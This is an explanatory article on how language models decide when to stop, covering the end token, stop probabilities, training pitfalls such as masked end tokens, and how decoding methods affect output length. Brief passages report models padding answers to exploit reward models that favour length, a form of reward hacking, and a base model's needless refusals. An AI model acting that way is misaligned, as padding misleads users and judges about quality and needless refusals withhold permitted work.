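# End-of-sequence probability and length bias in language models

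## How does a language model end its output?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or one of a few special symbols that readers normally never see. One of these symbols, the end-of-sequence token (EOS, or end token), marks the end of a text, and the output stops when the model produces it. The end-of-sequence probability is the probability the model gives this token at a given point. It largely determines how long the model's answers are. It is also related to "length bias", a term researchers use for a tendency towards output that is either too short or too long.

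### The end token

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it takes the prompt and the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A decoding method then uses these probabilities to pick one token. The simplest method draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program adds the token to the text and repeats the process. For example, if the text so far is "The capital of France is", most of the probability will fall on "Paris". At the next step, most of it may fall on a full stop. After the full stop, the end token might get 60%, with the rest spread over the many tokens that could start another sentence about France.

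The model assigns a probability to the end token in the same way as to every other token. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a choice, at every position, between adding content and ending the sequence. Standard presentations of hidden Markov models, an older family of probabilistic models common in speech research, did not include an end token. Newman and colleagues trace the insistence on including one to natural language processing work in the late 1990s. The argument for it is that a model that writes from left to right has to spread its probability over texts of every length, and it can do this by choosing at each position whether to stop.

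No content can follow the end token. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of these systems, expresses this by giving a padding token probability one at every later position.

### Limits, stop strings and turns

Output can also stop for reasons other than the end token. A developer can set a token limit, and the software will cut the text off there, even mid-word. A developer can also name a stop string, such as "END", and the software stops when that string appears in the output. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, lists seven labels for why a response stopped. They cover a natural end of turn, a token limit, a stop string, a full context window (the most text the model can handle at once), a call to an outside tool, a pause in a long series of tool calls, and a refusal. Anyone who measures the length of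 a model's answers has to separate these cases, because a response cut off at its limit gives only a lower bound on how long the full answer would have been.

In the extreme case, called non-termination, the model never produces the end token, and the output continues until it reaches the limit. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) defines a non-terminating sequence as one that has no end token and is therefore infinitely long. A response can also be cut off because the limit is too low. For example, one of Anthropic's code samples requests an explanation of quantum physics in at most ten tokens, and any sensible explanation would be longer.

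A chat model has to end its turn without ending the conversation. Its training text marks the boundaries between speakers with special tokens, and an end-of-turn token serves as the end token. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the tokens that several open model families treat as endings. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has a single end-of-text token, and the chat version adds an end-of-message token. The chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 have three, for the end of a text, a message and a turn.

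OpenAI uses a more elaborate format for its gpt-oss models. When asked "What is 2 + 2?", the model first writes a short reasoning message and closes it with an end-of-message token, after which generation continues. It then writes the answer and closes it with a different token, which stops generation. A third token stops generation so that outside software can run a tool.

When several tokens can end the output, Yang and colleagues calculate the stop probability by adding the probabilities of those tokens. If there are two such tokens, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03, the chance of stopping at that step is 0.05.

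A model can even end its output before generating any text. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes returns an empty response, particularly after a tool result. One cause the company gives is a conversation history in which user text follows every tool result, so Claude continues the pattern by ending its turn.

### From stop probability to length

The stop probability hₜ is the probability that the model assigns to the end token at step t, given the prompt and the text so far. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that hₜ is exactly the probability that a text is complete at this point, given that it begins this way. If 1,000 texts in a collection began with the same paragraph and 30 of them ended there, the right stop probability after that paragraph would be 0.03.

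Statisticians know this kind of quantity as a hazard. In survival analysis, the study of how long things last, the hazard is the chance that a machine fails at a given time, given that it has lasted until then. *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same definition to the length of a text. The distribution of lengths follows directly. For an output to have length n, counting the end token, the model must continue at each of the first n − 1 steps and then stop at step n:

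P(L = n) = hₙ × (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ₋₁)

Here L is the output length. The stop probability depends on the wording so far, which varies between runs, so hₜ is the average stop probability over outputs still going at step t.

In the simplest case, the stop probability hₜ is constant, and a small change in it has a large effect on length. If hₜ is 0.01, the mean length is 1/0.01 = 100 tokens. Lowering hₜ to 0.005 raises the chance of continuing at each step only from 99% to 99.5%, but it doubles the mean length to 200 tokens. The share of outputs longer than 500 tokens grows even more, from less than 1% to about 8%.

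A constant end probability is unrealistic because text rarely ends mid-sentence. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) note in *Less is More* that a well-trained model typically predicts the end token right after a full stop. If a model can stop only at the end of a sentence, with a probability of 0.1 each time, and every sentence has 20 tokens, it writes ten sentences on average, which is again 200 tokens (201 with the end token). Halving the probability to 0.05 raises the average to 400 tokens.

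Neither of these models has a planned length. Each averages 200 tokens through a repeated local choice about whether to stop, and individual outputs vary widely around that average. A stop probability that rises as the answer nears completion is enough to bring most outputs close to one length. If it is zero for the first 150 tokens and 0.1 at each step after that, outputs average 160 tokens and nearly nine in ten fall between 151 and 170. A model can therefore have a typical output length without fixing it in advance. Real models may still do some planning. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) could read a rough estimate of the remaining length from models' internal states, even before the first token of the answer, though the estimate shifts as the text goes on.

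The formula also covers outputs that fail to stop. With a constant stop probability of 0.001, about 37% of outputs would still be running at a limit of 1,000 tokens. Without a limit, they would all end eventually, but some outputs can run forever if the stop probability shrinks quickly enough. For example, if h₁ is 1/4, h₂ is 1/9, h₃ is 1/16 and so on, half of all outputs would never end.

### The stages of training

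These probabilities come from training, which for a modern chat model happens in stages, starting with pretraining. At each position in a very large collection of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about Jeb Bush, John McCain, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that has been through the later stages, outputs the name and the dates in office, then stops.

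Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example prompts with answers to imitate. The model is still trained to predict the next token, and only the text is different. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the purpose is to teach the model to follow instructions and write well-formatted responses.

For many prompts, nobody can write down a single right answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. A preference pair records this judgement as two answers to the same prompt, with the preferred one labelled. Annotators often rank several answers at once, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes, and each ranking yields several pairs. Another language model can also judge the answers.

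A reward model learns from these pairs to give any answer a single score. In the usual set-up, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point gap gives about 73%.

Preference training then shifts the language model towards the answers that judges prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

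Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and score. In mathematics or programming, the score can come from a fixed piece of software that checks the final answer or runs tests on the code, then returns a reward of one or zero. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as teaching form, preference training as teaching taste, and training with verifiable rewards as teaching judgement.

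Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning updates the model token by token, whereas RLHF works on whole responses. This difference matters for length. In a fine-tuning example, the end token is one target among perhaps hundreds. RLHF scores the whole answer, and the answer's length can raise or lower that score.

### Two opposite meanings of "length bias"

In machine translation research, length bias usually means that output is too short. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, use the term for the tendency of translation models to stop early, and Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, showed that the most probable translation is often the empty one. Short-output bias is a clearer name. It concerns the most probable complete output, which can be very different from what the model usually writes. Suppose the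 probability of stopping at the first step is 0.001, and each token of a good 50-token answer, including the end token, has a probability of 0.8. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014, so the empty output is about 70 times more probable. But if tokens are sampled from the model's probabilities, the output will be non-empty 999 times out of 1,000.

In research on chat models, length bias means nearly the opposite: a human judge, a model judge or a reward model favours the longer of two answers. Training on such judgements can lengthen a model's output. Length preference is a better name for this, since the bias is in the judging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "length bias" both to reward models that favour wordy answers and to newer ones that penalise them.

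Short-output bias and length preference can coexist in the same model. The empty output can be the model's single most probable one, while the answers it actually writes, after training on judgements that favour length, are too long. Both faults involve the end token. *The Devil is in the EOS* (Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva, 2025), a paper on image captioning, treats stopping too early and failing to stop as two sides of the same problem.

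### Long and needlessly long

A proof or a working program may need thousands of tokens, and stopping earlier would leave it incomplete. Output is needlessly long when part of it could be cut without losing anything useful to the reader. Fein and colleagues observe that school mathematics makes this difference easy to see, because the same correct solution can be compact or padded. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how such padding can arise in training when the reward model reliably gives longer output a higher score without a matching gain in helpfulness or accuracy.

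Padding of this kind, such as restated questions and repeated caveats, can run all the way through an answer, and it may well impress a judge. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns that a longer answer can look better than a short one without being better. In other cases, the extra text comes after the answer is complete. Yang and colleagues describe models that reach the correct result early and then repeat themselves until they hit the token limit, which is a failure to stop and not a sign of further reasoning. A token count alone does not distinguish these cases from a thorough answer, so somebody has to read the text. It also does not show whether the extra statements are true. Factual precision measures this as the share of an answer's checkable statements that evidence supports.

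## How does a model learn when to stop?

In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a model learns when to stop by predicting the next token. An end-of-sequence token follows the last word of each training text, and the model learns to predict it like any other token. This procedure doesn't set a target length.

### The training signal

At each position in a training text, the software looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is 0 if the probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was one half and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for an open-source fine-tuning tool, gives the loss for a whole example as the sum over its tokens:

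L = − Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t. Researchers call this the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. Let z be the end token's score and p its probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is:

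- p − 1 at the position where the text ends
- p at every other position

Training moves the score z against the derivative, so z rises in proportion to 1 − p where the text ends and falls in proportion to p everywhere else.

Training on a document with 999 ordinary tokens and one end token pushes the end token's logit up once and down 999 times, but the pushes differ in size. If the model gives the end token a probability of 0.001 at every position, the push up has size 0.999 and each push down has size 0.001. The 999 pushes down add up to 0.999, so they cancel the push up and leave no net bias towards continuing.

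The same holds in any particular context. Suppose a context occurs N times in the training text and the text ends there k times. The derivatives add up to (N − k)p − k(1 − p), which simplifies to Np − k. This is zero when p = k/N, the true frequency of ending in that context. In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 texts end after the same opening paragraph, so the pushes balance at p = 0.03, where 970 pushes down of 0.03 and 30 pushes up of 0.97 each total 29.1. The rarity of the end token therefore does not by itself make a model continue past where it should stop.

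Because stops are rare, mistakes about stopping add little to the training loss. A model that has learned a stop probability of 0.005 where the true one is 0.01 writes twice as much as it should, as in the earlier example. The extra loss is 0.01 × log(0.01/0.005) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.995), or about 0.002 per token. The total loss on ordinary text is often around 2, so the mistake is easy to miss for a developer who watches only the total.

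The model may not reach this optimum, because long contexts almost never repeat exactly and it has to generalise from similar ones, which it can do badly. The optimum also may not match what users want, since k/N is a frequency in the training text. A model trained on longer answers, for instance, will learn lower stop probabilities.

### How the end token drops out of training

In fine-tuning, developers often use a loss mask to leave out the prompt, so that the model learns only to write answers. If the mask also covers the end token, training no longer raises that token's score where the answer ends. It still lowers the score at every other trained position, because the end token takes some of the probability there. The derivatives now add up to (N − k)p, which is zero only when p is zero. Masking the end token therefore trains the model never to stop. These reductions in score shrink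 along with p, so a model that had already learned to stop may keep some of that tendency for a while.

Padding can accidentally keep a model from learning when to stop. Training software processes several texts at once and fills the shorter ones up to a common length with a padding token. It masks the padding because the model doesn't need to learn to predict it. When a model has no padding token, developers often reuse the end token. The software may then mask every copy of that token, including the real one at the end of the text. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns developers to keep the two tokens different, because otherwise the model may not properly predict the end token.

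A user of the company's forum described the symptoms in a thread called *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*. The user had fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on texts with end tokens in them. The loss fell steadily, but every output ran to the length limit. The user traced the fault to the component that prepares the training batches, which always masks the padding token. The falling loss is expected, since a masked token contributes nothing to it.

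Context limits cause a different problem. Models train on blocks of a fixed size, say 4,000 tokens, and some documents are longer. If the software cuts a document at 4,000 tokens and discards the rest, it also discards the end token. Survival analysis calls such a document censored, because we know only that it lasted at least 4,000 tokens. This does no harm within the first 4,000 tokens, because the document did continue at each of those steps, and documents that ended there still push the stop probability up. But the training data contains no endings beyond 4,000 tokens, so the model's stop probability there is an extrapolation from shorter texts.

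Packing avoids the waste by joining documents end to end, with an end token between them, and slicing the result into blocks. Every end token survives, but the ending of a long document may land in a block without its beginning, and the model then learns to end a text without access to its opening. Careless versions of either method do more damage. If the software leaves out the end tokens between packed documents, the model learns that one text runs straight into another. If it adds an end token to a truncated document, the model learns to stop in mid-sentence.

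### A reasoning score halved by a loss mask

Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe how a masked end token affected a model at the Chinese technology company Baidu. They continued pretraining a partly trained model on 200 billion tokens, of which half were general text, 30% mathematics and 20% code. Scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks but fell from 47.27 to 25.14 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems.

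The score also fell on multiple-choice questions, from 47.48 to 21.18. These questions need only a short answer from a fixed list, so the team doubted the obvious explanation that the model had become worse at reasoning. They examined 5,545 of these questions. The scoring software extracts the answer from each response and checks it, usually by exact match. The extracted text had a median length of 3 characters before the extra training and 96 afterwards, when a tenth of the extracted answers were longer than 1,900 characters.

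The model was giving the right answer but then kept generating text. In one response, it correctly concluded that the answer was "Yes" and immediately began generating a web page about calculating expected investment returns. About 60% of these continuations began with the special token that marks the start of a new web document in Baidu's training data.

Li and colleagues then checked the training data and code. End tokens made up 0.1% of all tokens and were correctly placed between documents, but the code masked their loss. The team repeated the training with the same data and settings, changing only the code to restore the loss on end tokens. The BBH score rose to 66.44, well above the original.

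| | Before the extra training | End token masked | End token restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH score | 47.27 | 25.14 | 66.44 |
| Extracted text starts with the correct answer | 50.39% | 69.25% | 69.31% |
| Share of those that run on past it | 0.18% | 62.66% | 0.31% |
| Median length of extracted text, in characters | 3 | 96 | 3 |

The last three rows cover only the 5,545 problems that the team examined, where run-ons account for nearly all of the loss. With the end token masked, 69.25% of extracted answers started correctly, and the scorer accepted 37.34% of those. The product, 25.86%, is the score on these problems. With the end token restored, the share that started correctly hardly changed, but the scorer accepted 99.69% of those answers. So the extra pretraining had improved the model's reasoning, but masking the end token had hidden the improvement.

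The problem was hard to see on the other benchmarks. Most scores kept rising with the end token masked, probably because they depend less on where the output stops. Masking had also hurt some of these scores without anyone noticing. On HumanEval, a programming test, the score rose from 28.05 to 32.32 with the mask but reached 42.07 without it. A few scores fell slightly when the team restored the end token, such as MATH, which went from 43.04 to 42.30. Each setting was trained only once, but a 41-point swing on BBH is far too large to be noise.

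### Giving the end token more weight

A mask gives the end token a weight of zero in the loss, and ordinary training gives it a weight of one. Developers can also choose a larger weight w. The derivatives for a context then add up to (N − k)p − wk(1 − p), and at the balance point:

p/(1 − p) = w × k/(N − k)

The weight multiplies the odds of stopping. In the example where 30 texts out of 1,000 end at a certain point, a weight of 5 raises the optimal stop probability from 0.03 to about 0.13. If the true stop probability is 0.01 at every step, the same weight cuts the mean length from 100 tokens to about 21. The weight makes no difference where the training texts always continue or always end, because the optimal stop probability stays at 0 or 1. A heavier weight therefore acts mainly where a text might or might not end, and makes the model stop there more often than the training texts do.

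Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Matter Equally*, trained a model to write chest X-ray reports, giving extra weight to the end token and to words for diseases. Much of a radiology report consists of stock phrases, such as "the lungs are clear", and the end token appears only once. They kept an existing medical model fixed and trained small add-on modules on 1,000 reports. They then compared the model's reports with the radiologists' own, and counted a report as too long or too short if its length differed by more than five words.

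With a weight of 1 on the end token, 82.86% of the reports that the model LLaVA-Med wrote for MIMIC-CXR, one of the two X-ray collections tested, were more than five words longer than the radiologist's, and 9.14% were more than five words shorter. Raising the weight to 5 cut the share that were too long to 31.84% but raised the share that were too short to 44.80%. The average report went from 24 words longer than the radiologist's to 5 words shorter. The share within the five-word margin rose from 8.00% to 23.36%, but about three quarters of the reports were still outside it.

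On the other collection, CheXpert Plus, the same change made reports longer. The average rose from 34 to 45 words, the share that were too short fell from 49.49% to 30.49%, and the share that were too long rose from 23.04% to 39.99%. The formula doesn't account for this, since a heavier weight never lowers the optimal stop probability. The likely reason is that the modules were still far from the optimum after 1,000 examples, and the stronger signal mostly helped them learn where reports end. Wu and colleagues do find that the stop probability peaks more sharply where the radiologist's report ended. Even so, the typical error in length stayed at about 19 words. The average length was within one word of the radiologists' because reports that were too long and too short now nearly cancelled out.

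Better stopping did not always come with better content. On MIMIC-CXR, the version trained with no loss on the end token had the best score on RadGraph, which measures how well a report's findings match the radiologist's. It scored 22.00, compared with 18.06 when the end token's loss had a weight of 5, although another clinical measure improved. In work on false statements in image descriptions, Yue and colleagues adjust the end token's loss more selectively.

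### The right frequency for the wrong text

A base model with perfect stop probabilities would still make a poor assistant. Its probabilities describe the documents it trained on, and on the web a paragraph that answers a question usually has more text after it.

An experiment from 2024 shows how much of the difference between a base model and an assistant lies in small corrections of this kind. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, took the base version of Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, and left its parameters alone. Instead they wrote three rules by hand that changed its probabilities at each step:

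- The end token's score rises steadily with the length of the answer.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed change in score. For example, "I" and "should" become less likely, because the base model often used such words to start a needless refusal.
- Every token that has already appeared in the answer gets a penalty.

Adding an amount s to the end token's score multiplies its odds by eˢ, so an amount that grows steadily with length has little effect at first and a large effect later. Suppose the amount grows by 0.01 per token and the model's stop probability without it is always 0.001. With it, the stop probability is about 0.02 after 300 tokens and about 0.29 after 600.

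The team had a model judge compare the answers with those of a version of Llama 2 7B given ordinary fine-tuning on 1,030 examples. They corrected for the judge's length preference, and a win rate of 50% would have meant equal quality. The unmodified base model won 2.4% of the time, and the model with all three rules won 24.4%. Removing the end-token rule lowered the win rate the most, to 10.4%, compared with 14.3% without the repetition penalty and 16.3% without the fifteen token changes.

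The stopping rule was therefore the most valuable of the three, though it needed the other two. The win rate was still far below 50%, and the team had tuned the rules by hand on a separate set of questions. In the same paper, models trained on answers alone, without the questions, did much better, winning 43.3% of the time. This training teaches a model what an answer looks like, including where it ends, but cannot teach it which answer belongs to which question. Hewitt and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from learning where to end.

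### What a model tracks in order to stop

The end-token rule depends only on the number of tokens, so it pushes a one-line answer and a long recipe towards the same length. A trained model has to rely on more than the token count, and several groups have looked inside models for the information it uses.

Newman and colleagues trained pairs of small models on the same data, one with end tokens and one without, and tested both on sequences longer than any in training. To compare only the content of the outputs, they blocked the end token during the test and cut each output at the best place.

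In the simplest task, the models had to close nested brackets of two types in the right order. They were tested on sequences about ten times as long as the training ones. The models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text token by token and carry a fixed-size internal state from one step to the next. For brackets nested up to six deep, the model trained without end tokens scored 0.98 and the one trained with them scored 0.68. The internal states suggest that learning where to stop led the second model to track its position, which interfered with closing the brackets correctly. Its states drifted steadily as the sequence went on, so the same arrangement of open brackets had a different state early and late. Past the longest training length, the states moved into a region the model had never used, and it began to make mistakes.

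The second task was SCAN, in which a model translates commands such as "walk left twice" into a list of actions. The team trained models on short action lists and tested them on longer ones. When the training lists had up to 22 actions, LSTMs scored 61% without end tokens and 18% with them. The gap was much smaller for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, which scored 58% without end tokens and 53% with them.

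Transformers had great trouble stopping at the right point. A transformer trained with end tokens on lists of up to 36 actions got every longer list right when the researchers chose where to cut it, but none right when the model's own end token determined the length. The model had learned that lists end by a certain length and applied this to lists that should have gone on, which is a separate problem from short-output bias.

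In the third task, translation from German to English, removing the end token made no consistent difference. Newman and colleagues suggest that ordinary sentences contain many other clues to their length, so models trained with or without end tokens could track it. A model trained without end tokens also needs something else to decide when it stops. In the bracket task, a simple classifier could do this by reading the model's internal state, and it was right at least 92% of the time on the long sequences.

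*Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026) gives a more exact account of stopping in very small networks. The networks had to repeat a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times, as instructed, and then produce the end token. They received no further input after reading the instruction, so from then on the stopping point had to be implicit in their internal state.

In simple recurrent networks, the state encoded the number of tokens still to come. A network that had finished two of four copies was in nearly the same state as one that had finished one of three. Dräger then shifted the state at the boundary between two copies to where it would have been with one fewer copy left. The network stopped one copy early, and in 94.4% of new sequences the whole shortened output was correct. This is good evidence that the count controls stopping rather than merely correlating with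 it.

A second type of network, a linear state space model, used a different method. Its state has 64 parts that rotate at different speeds. During copying, their effects on the end token's score largely cancel out, but near the right moment to stop, they line up and raise the score. When Dräger turned each part by a random angle, the networks still copied the symbols almost perfectly but stopped at the right time in less than 5% of cases.

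In both types of network, the end token stays less likely than the correct symbol until the copying is finished, even though the state already determines when that will change. The stopping time can therefore be fixed while the stop probability at a given step is still low. It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The networks were tiny, the task specified how much to write, and every sequence had the same length, so the experiment could not show whether the networks counted tokens or copies. Dräger did not test transformers, which have no single state that passes from step to step and instead attend to all the earlier tokens each time.

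The best evidence on transformers comes from Merzouk and colleagues, who estimated the remaining length of a response with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal values. They used it mainly on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, the probe's estimate for Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the prompt was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length. No estimate from the prompt could be perfect, since repeated answers to the same problem differed by about 35 tokens. About half of the probe's advantage over guessing the median could be obtained from the prompt's wording and length alone.

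The estimate improves as the answer goes on. For the same model and problems, reading the internal state at every token gave an average error of 37 tokens, against 44 for an estimate that started from the prompt and counted down. *OUTLETS* (2026) predicts answer length so that companies running language models can schedule their hardware. It also updates its prediction during the answer, because the prompt alone does not determine what the model will write. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) tests how well the internal states of models writing summaries predict the number of tokens written so far, rather than the number remaining.

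The estimate of remaining length can also go up. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", usually a sign that it was about to reconsider, the estimate rose by 73 tokens on average. That is consistent with reconsidering making the answer longer. But there were only 55 such cases, and the probe may have learned only that "Wait" tends to come early in long answers.

Merzouk and colleagues also tried to change the length directly by shifting Llama's internal state along the direction that the probe had found. Shifting it one way reduced the average answer from 227 tokens to 155, and shifting it the other way increased the average to 283. This resembles Dräger's experiment but is weaker evidence, because they did not check whether a random direction would have a similar effect or whether the answers were still correct. Even if shifting along this direction changes the length, the model may not use the direction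 to determine when to stop.

They also left out every answer that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, because its true length was unknown. On the dataset with the longest answers, this removed more than 30% of Llama's output. The results therefore describe only answers that ended by themselves. It is still unknown whether a model that fails to stop has a wrong estimate of the remaining length, or has a sensible estimate that does not lead it to produce the end token.

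## How does the decoding method change where the output ends?

A trained model assigns a probability to stopping at each step, and the decoding method determines how that probability affects where the output ends. With the same probabilities, one method can stop after about 50 tokens, another can run forever, and a third can return an empty output.

### The common methods

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, illustrate the weakness of plain sampling, the simple random draw, with a model that has learned perfectly from 100-word stories with a misspelling in one word in ten. Its own stories will have ten misspellings on average, even though the correct spelling is the most probable choice for every word. Most developers therefore use a method that favours probable tokens:

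- Greedy choice takes the most probable token at every step.
- Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability passes a threshold, such as 0.9.
- A temperature below 1 shifts probability from rare tokens to common ones. It raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1.
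- Beam search works on several partial outputs at once. At each step it extends all of them with every possible token and keeps the most probable results, up to a fixed number called the beam width. A finished output stays in the running, and the search ends when a finished output is the most probable one left.

Exact search finds the most probable complete output of all. It is too slow for everyday use, but researchers use it to study models.

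Suppose that at every step the end token has a probability of 0.02 and the most likely content token has 0.5. Ten other tokens have 0.03 each, and hundreds of rarer ones share the remaining 0.18.

| Decoding method | Where the output ends |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | After 50 tokens on average |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | After about 650 tokens on average |
| Greedy choice | Never |
| Top-k, k = 10 | Never |
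| Top-k, k = 12 | After 41 tokens on average |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.7 | Never |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.9 | After about 45 tokens on average |
| Beam search, width 4 | Never |
| Beam search, width 12 | Immediately (empty output) |
| Exact search | Immediately (empty output) |

The end token ranks twelfth here. If top-k or nucleus sampling removes it, its probability becomes zero. If the sampling method keeps it, its probability rises a little, because the remaining tokens share all the probability.

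Exact search returns the empty output because no single longer text is as probable. The empty output has probability 0.02, a text with one content token has probability at most 0.01, and any particular text of 50 tokens, counting the end token, has probability at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Beam search can fail with either a narrow or a wide beam. With a width of 4, the end token is never among the candidates kept, so the search behaves like greedy choice. With a width of 12, the empty output survives the first step. The probability of the best unfinished text then halves at each step, from 0.5 at the first to 0.016 at the sixth. By then the empty output is more probable, and the search returns it.

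### A theorem about endless output

In a real model, the probability of the end token changes from step to step, so a decoding method that excludes the token at one step may allow it at a later one. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that there is no guarantee the token will ever be allowed.

Plain sampling always ends if the model uses a softmax and its internal state stays within fixed bounds. The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, and the bounds keep the stop probability at or above a minimum ξ > 0. The chance that an output is still going after t steps is then at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero as t grows.

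The theorem covers decoding methods that consider only the most probable tokens and exclude at least one token at every step. For some models that always end under plain sampling, such a method is certain to produce endless output. The proof uses a small recurrent network in which the end token's score is always negative and every other token's score is always positive. The end token therefore always ranks last, so excluding even one token removes it. Greedy decoding, top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and beam search can all fail this way.

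The theorem shows only that such models exist, so Welleck and colleagues also measured how often trained models failed to stop. They trained small networks on sentences from Wikipedia, gave them the first ten tokens of new sentences, and had them generate up to 1,500 more, over ten times the length of the longest training sequence. Under greedy choice, 12.35% of continuations from a simple recurrent network (a tanh-RNN) reached the limit without ending, compared with 1.53% from an LSTM. With plain sampling, every continuation ended. With beam search, the simple network failed to stop in 1.38% of continuations at a width of 2 and 0.25% at a width of 4. A small GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia reached the limit in 37.91% of continuations under greedy choice, though the limit in that test was only 500 tokens.

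One remedy is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step of top-k or nucleus sampling. The probability of stopping is then never lower than the probability the model assigns to the end token, so the guarantee for plain sampling still holds. This doesn't help greedy decoding, which keeps only one candidate.

### Models that have to stop

For greedy choice and beam search, Welleck and colleagues changed the model itself. Their self-terminating model computes the stop probability separately from the other tokens, in such a way that it can only rise. At step t it is at least

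1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ

where ε is a small number that the developer chooses. Once the stop probability passes one half, greedy choice has to take the end token. With ε = 0.001 this happens by step 693 at the latest, and with ε = 0.0001 it can take about 6,900 steps. The measurements fit this. At 0.001 every greedy continuation ended within 1,500 tokens, and at 0.0001 a few still ran over.

The guarantee made the models worse at predicting text. Perplexity, the usual measure of this (lower is better), rose from 178 to 186 for the LSTM with ε = 0.001, and from 20.92 to 27.25 for GPT-2.

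Choi, Cho and Lee blame the rule that the stop probability can only rise. In *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model*, they give the example of a training set with two texts, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." The right stop probability is high after "boy" and drops sharply if the sentence goes on. Their version allows this. It keeps the floor of 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ but lets the model put the stop probability anywhere between the floor and 1:

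hₜ = fₜ + λₜ(1 − fₜ)

Here fₜ is the floor and λₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes at each step. The floor still approaches 1, so greedy decoding, top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and beam search must all end eventually.

The eventual end can come well after the model's length limit. With ε = 0.00001, a fine-tuned GPT-2 had a perplexity of 20.69, as good as the ordinary version's 20.72. But at that setting the floor takes about 69,000 steps to reach one half, and GPT-2 can handle only 1,024 tokens. Under greedy decoding, 23% of continuations passed 1,000 tokens, hardly better than the ordinary model's 27%. Raising ε to 0.0005 cut this to 7% but increased perplexity to 21.63.

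### Why the most probable output is often too short

Machine translation researchers long relied on beam search, which was biased toward short outputs. Wider beams come closer to the most probable translation, but they produced shorter and often worse translations.

Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, found the same problem in a system that suggested chat replies, which were too short even after the system was trained on billions of examples. They trace this to a mismatch between training and search. Training compares tokens one position at a time, so it changes the model little once the correct token is clearly the most probable at each position. Search compares whole replies, and a reply's probability drops with every added token. Suppose the correct reply's first token has a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one-token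 reply has 0.4. If each later token of the correct reply has a probability of 0.8, two more tokens reduce that reply's probability to about 0.38, below that of the wrong one. The problem is worse for a question like "How are you?", which has so many good answers that none of them can have a high probability.

They checked this on replies from Reddit and film subtitles. In 27% of the wrong predictions on Reddit and 21% on subtitles, the correct reply scored higher than the predicted one at the token where the two diverged, but lower overall. For correct replies of more than four tokens, accuracy fell once the beam was wider than 1 on Reddit or 5 on subtitles.

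Stahlberg and Byrne measured the bias by running exact search on 2,169 English sentences with an English–German model. Their search drops a partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far, because adding tokens can only lower its probability. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and for nearly all of those longer than 40 tokens. Greedy search and beam search with a width of 10 never returned an empty translation. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and beam search scored 30.3. Beam search produced much better translations because it missed the most probable one for 57.7% of the sentences.

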